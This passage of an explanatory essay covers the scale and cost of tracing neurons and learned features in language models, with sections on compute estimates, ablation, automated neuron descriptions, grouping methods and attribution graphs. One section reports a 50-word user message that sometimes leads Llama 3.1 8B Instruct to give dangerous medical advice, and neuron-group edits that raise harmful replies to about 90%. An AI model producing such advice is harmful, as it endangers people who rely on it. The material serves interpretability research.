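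The weights also contain more information than a map of a brain's wiring. *Visualizing Weights* points out that such a map shows only which weights are not zero, so neuroscientists would still have to find out whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly.

Olah's essay adds that convolutional networks have far fewer distinct neurons because they share weights across the image. It puts the human primary visual cortex at about 150 million neurons and the early layers of InceptionV1 at about 1,000 distinct ones, few enough to study individually. A transformer likewise reuses its neurons at every token, so longer texts don't add new ones. But Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450 times as many distinct MLP neurons as those early layers.

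Someone who can only prompt a model and read its replies cannot trace its units. More prompts would not help, because networks with different units can produce identical outputs on every input, as in the earlier rotation example.

Anyone with suitable hardware can trace neurons in models with public weights, such as the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Tracing learned features also requires a dictionary. The open-source library *circuit-tracer*, for example, works only with models for which someone has already trained transcoders. Only the developer of a closed model such as Claude, and people it gives access to, can trace that model's neurons or features. Outsiders can explore the graphs that Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they cannot trace a new prompt or repeat the interventions.

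### Hundreds of billions of connections

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total, and a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. A neuron can feed only neurons in later layers, so the number of pairs that could have a direct connection is

$$\frac{32\times31}{2}\times14{,}336^2 \approx 1.02\times10^{11}$$

Because Llama's MLPs are gated, each pair has two virtual weights. At two bytes per weight, a table of these connections would take up 408 GB, about 25 times as much as the model's own 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 GB at the same precision. The table would contain no new information, since every entry can be computed from the model's weights.

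Each virtual weight is a dot product of two lists of 4,096 numbers, which takes about 8,200 operations, so computing the whole table takes about $1.7\times10^{15}$ operations. Estimates by Ameisen and colleagues imply that an H100 chip performs about $5\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second. At that speed, one chip could compute the table in under four seconds, although saving it would take longer.

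Routes through attention heads make the table far larger. A route through one head can use any of the 32 heads in each layer after the first neuron's, up to and including the second neuron's. Counting gate and value connections separately gives these totals:

| Route between two neurons | Virtual weights | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 204 billion | 0.4 TB |
| Through one head | 72 trillion | 144 TB |
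| Through two heads | 17,000 trillion | 34,000 TB |

An analyst can compute any of these when needed, without storing them all, but there are too many for a person to read. At one entry per second, reading even the direct table would take about 6,500 years. Many of its entries would be interference weights, and the analyst would still need the attention shares for each text for the entries that cover routes through heads.

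### Testing every weight

To find out which connections matter, an analyst could ablate every weight in turn, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did for samples of weights in small models. Suppose the analyst runs Llama 3.1 8B on a million tokens for each weight. One token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or $1.6\times10^{10}$ in total. The full test would then take

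$$8\times10^9 \;\times\; 10^6 \;\times\; 1.6\times10^{10} \approx 1.3\times10^{26}$$

operations. This would keep one H100 busy for about 8,000 years, or 10,000 of them for about ten months.

The estimate leaves out the compute for comparing tokens in attention, which is small for short texts. It also counts every run from the first layer, though reusing the activity of the layers before the ablated weight would roughly halve the compute. But the estimate covers only one ablation per weight and no explanation of the result. Scoring 100 candidate rules for each weight on the same amount of text, with two runs per rule, would multiply the estimate by about 200. Ablating every pair of weights to look for backups would multiply it by 4 billion.

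Ablating whole neurons takes much less compute. With 458,752 neurons and the same million tokens, it takes about $7.3\times10^{21}$ operations, or 4,100 hours on one H100. Each run can also record how every later neuron changes, which gives an average total effect for all 102 billion pairs. Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a similar amount of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 3,844 H100 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and 210 hours for one with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version.

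Computing gradients takes even less compute. A forward and a backward pass together take about three times as much compute as a forward pass alone. For a million tokens, that is about a minute and a half on one H100, while ablating each weight would take nearly 3 billion times as long.

A simple gradient estimate can give an important weight a score of zero, because training pushes the average gradient of the loss towards zero. Suppose the loss is $(w-2)^2$ and training has reached its minimum at $w=2$. The gradient there is 0, but setting $w$ to 0 raises the loss from 0 to 4. An analyst can avoid this problem by scoring each token separately, so that positive and negative gradients do not cancel, or by also measuring the curvature of the loss.

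Even well-designed estimates are only approximate. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect of ablating the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Their graphs predicted the effects of changing a feature reasonably well a few layers later, but much worse many layers later.

It therefore makes sense to use gradients to choose which weights to ablate. Ablating only the highest-scoring 0.1% of Llama's weights, on the same million tokens, would take about 71,000 H100 hours, which is expensive but possible for a large laboratory. This approach would still miss any important weight with a low score, such as one in an inactive backup.

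### Inputs that activate rare connections

A million tokens is also a small sample. If a connection acts on a share $p$ of tokens, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a connection acts on one token in 10 million, a sample of a million tokens has about a 10% chance of including a case where it acts. Raising that chance to 95% takes 30 million tokens, and describing what the connection does would require more than one example. These figures also assume that tokens are independent, which real tokens are not. A connection used only in Icelandic legal texts might act hundreds of times in one document and not at all in the next 100,000 documents.

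Covering every possible input is feasible only in a narrow domain. For example, Ameisen and colleagues could examine every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. General text has too many possible inputs to cover, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different texts of just ten tokens. The choice of texts therefore determines which connections a trace can reveal.

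More training data does not eliminate reconstruction error. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens of general and fine-tuning text. Its error averaged 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the largest transcoder for the smaller 18-layer model. Finding rare and dangerous behaviour would also require prompts designed to provoke it, because a random sample of ordinary text may not.

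The need for matched pairs such as "The parent" and "The parents" also limits coverage, because nobody can write a pair for every behaviour in advance. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison of units using only the original sentences to select each circuit. The circuits required were again considerably smaller with MLP neurons than with MLP outputs. But the researchers still used pairs to evaluate the circuits, so they showed only that they could select units without them.

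### Describing the units

No team could describe Llama's 458,752 neurons by hand, so researchers have language models write descriptions from texts that strongly activate each neuron, then test how well the descriptions predict its activity. Each description that Arora and colleagues used had scored best among 20 candidates on this test. At 20 candidates per description, describing every neuron's positive and negative activations separately would require about 18 million candidates.

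Texts that strongly activate a unit can suggest the wrong description. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled a feature as representing sums that end in 5, because of what followed the points in the texts where it activated. The feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could check every sum. They expect such mistakes to be much worse for features with fuzzier meanings, such as different kinds of refusal.

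The usual method also concentrates on text near the token where the unit is active. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether nearby text is enough. They selected 128 neurons at random from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the passages in 1,000 documents that activated them most. They then used gradients to divide each neuron's activation among the preceding tokens. The last eight tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. A neuron's effect can also be far from the token where it is active. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to the correct next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

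Because the researchers cut every document to 128 tokens, the test could not detect longer dependencies at all.

ADAG, the automatic pipeline that the paper introduces, therefore replaces the usual examples with two lists for each neuron and prompt. If $a$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ the embedding of input token $i$ and $y_j$ the score of possible next token $j$, the lists are

$$\text{input}_i = x_i\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = a\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial a}$$

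One list gives estimates of how much each token in the prompt contributed to a neuron's activation. A second list gives estimates of how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each possible next token. A language model describes each list separately, and other models predict the lists from the descriptions.

Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with a human expert's on eight groups of neurons from the Dallas circuit. The scores are average correlations between the predicted and actual lists:

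| Writer | Input descriptions | Output descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Language model | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The comparison favours the language model because its entry for each group was the best of 20 candidates, chosen by the same score used in the comparison. The test is also small, with eight groups from one well-studied circuit. Even so, a correlation of 0.77 means the input descriptions account for about 60% of the variation in the lists. The descriptions are therefore useful for a first reading but too inaccurate for predicting what an edit will do.

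### Grouping units into readable parts

Even if every unit had a good description, there would be far too many descriptions to read, so units have to be grouped. Grouping is also necessary because learned features can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. An explanation of how the model produces this word would have to combine several features, with different ones for different prompts.

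ADAG groups neurons whose lists are similar. For each prompt, it measures the similarity $A$ of two neurons' input lists and the similarity $C$ of their output lists, counts negative values as zero, and combines them as

$$S=\frac{2AC}{A+C}$$

Similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 give a score of 0.72. If the input lists have a similarity of 0.9 but the output lists have one of −0.3, the score is 0, whereas a simple average would be 0.3. So the formula separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. A clustering algorithm then groups the neurons by their average scores over all prompts, but a researcher has to choose the number of groups.

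On 50 questions about state capitals, with neurons divided into 64 groups, essentially no two neurons in the same group had completely opposite effects. But the groups were not sharply distinct, averaging only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the nearest other one. Removing most groups had little effect, but some had clear roles. For example, removing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%.

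A second test used a 50-word message that sometimes makes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give dangerous medical advice. In the message, the user complains about "ridiculous" advice, is in a hurry, and has forgotten which of five leftover pills to take. Arora and colleagues traced variants of the message, sorted the neurons into 20 groups, and changed one group at a time while the model answered the original message.

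| Change | Harmful replies | Incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 5% |
| Switch off a 13-neuron group that responds to "pills" | 88% | 21% |
| Double a 23-neuron group that responds to "ridiculous" | 90% | 13% |
| Switch off a 51-neuron group labelled "urgent medication reminders" | 0% | 0% |

The first two changes had large effects in the directions the traces predicted, but they also damaged some replies. The researchers think the last group handles following instructions in general, which its automatic label doesn't suggest, so such labels call for caution. Each percentage comes from 50 replies judged by another language model.

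Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler approach with transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model the descriptions of the 50 most influential features in a graph and asked it to sort them into named groups. The language model then assigned the remaining features to groups in batches, and finally merged or dropped groups. Annotating a graph of about 80 features cost 3 to 6 cents, and annotating one of about 585 cost 61 cents. Patel and colleagues cite one to two hours of a researcher's time for annotating a graph by hand.

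The automatic groups were compared with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model had to pick out the one feature in ten that belonged to a group. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups of roughly the same size as the human ones, and 67% for the human groups. This test favours the automatic method, because both the grouping and the test rely on the same kind of written description. In another test, the language model had to identify texts that activate a group's features, and it scored 82% for both kinds of group. The automatic method also found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known steps.

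*Circuit-Diff* (2026) points out that any method that groups units by their descriptions inherits the errors in those descriptions. It instead adopts a procedure by Birardi and Paulo, who record each feature's activation on a small set of test prompts about the relevant concepts, then use fixed rules to group features with similar activation patterns. This avoids those errors, but someone has to know which concepts to test, which is hard when the aim is to find out what an unfamiliar circuit does.

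Automatic grouping at least makes wide searches practical. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 short extracts from Wikipedia, had a language model pick the ten most interesting, then read those ten and found two worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model being studied continued with "Fork". Many features related to rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, which suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river.

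A million such graphs would cost $50,000 at 5 cents each, and annotating them by hand would take 500 to 1,000 people one year. The result would be a million separate accounts, each with its own groups. To describe the whole model, researchers would also have to work out which groups in different graphs correspond to the same part of the model.

### Long texts and the present scale

Building a graph takes more computation as the text gets longer. The method of Ameisen and colleagues runs one backward pass per active feature, and their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token. A 100-token prompt therefore needs about 23,500 passes. A 10,000-token prompt needs 100 times as many, and each pass covers 100 times as much text, so the work grows about 10,000-fold. Tracing a 500-token reply would take 500 graphs, one for each token the model chose.

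For longer prompts, researchers can start from the output, repeatedly trace the most influential remaining feature, and stop after a fixed number of features. This limits the number of passes but leaves out features that seemed less influential. Their usual pruning keeps only about one in 500 edges, which can still leave tens of thousands.

Explaining attention adds to the work. For a 1,000-token text, the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B compute about 512 million attention scores, each of which depends on many pairs of features.

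Published traces of neurons or learned features cover models with at least 32 billion parameters, but their texts are short:

| Work | Model | Text traced | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | An 18-layer model | Single prompts | Grouping features by hand |
| Arora and colleagues, neuron circuits | Llama 3.1 8B | Sentences and short questions | Choosing 23 of 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit |
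| Arora and colleagues, *ADAG* | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B | Short questions and a 50-word message | Choosing the number of groups |
| Patel and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | One or two sentences | Reading 10 of 1,000 graphs |

Claude 3.5 Haiku may be larger than any of these, but Anthropic has not published its size. All of this work traces particular outputs, not a complete model, so the number of parameters shows only how large a model the method can run on, not how much of that model anyone has explained.
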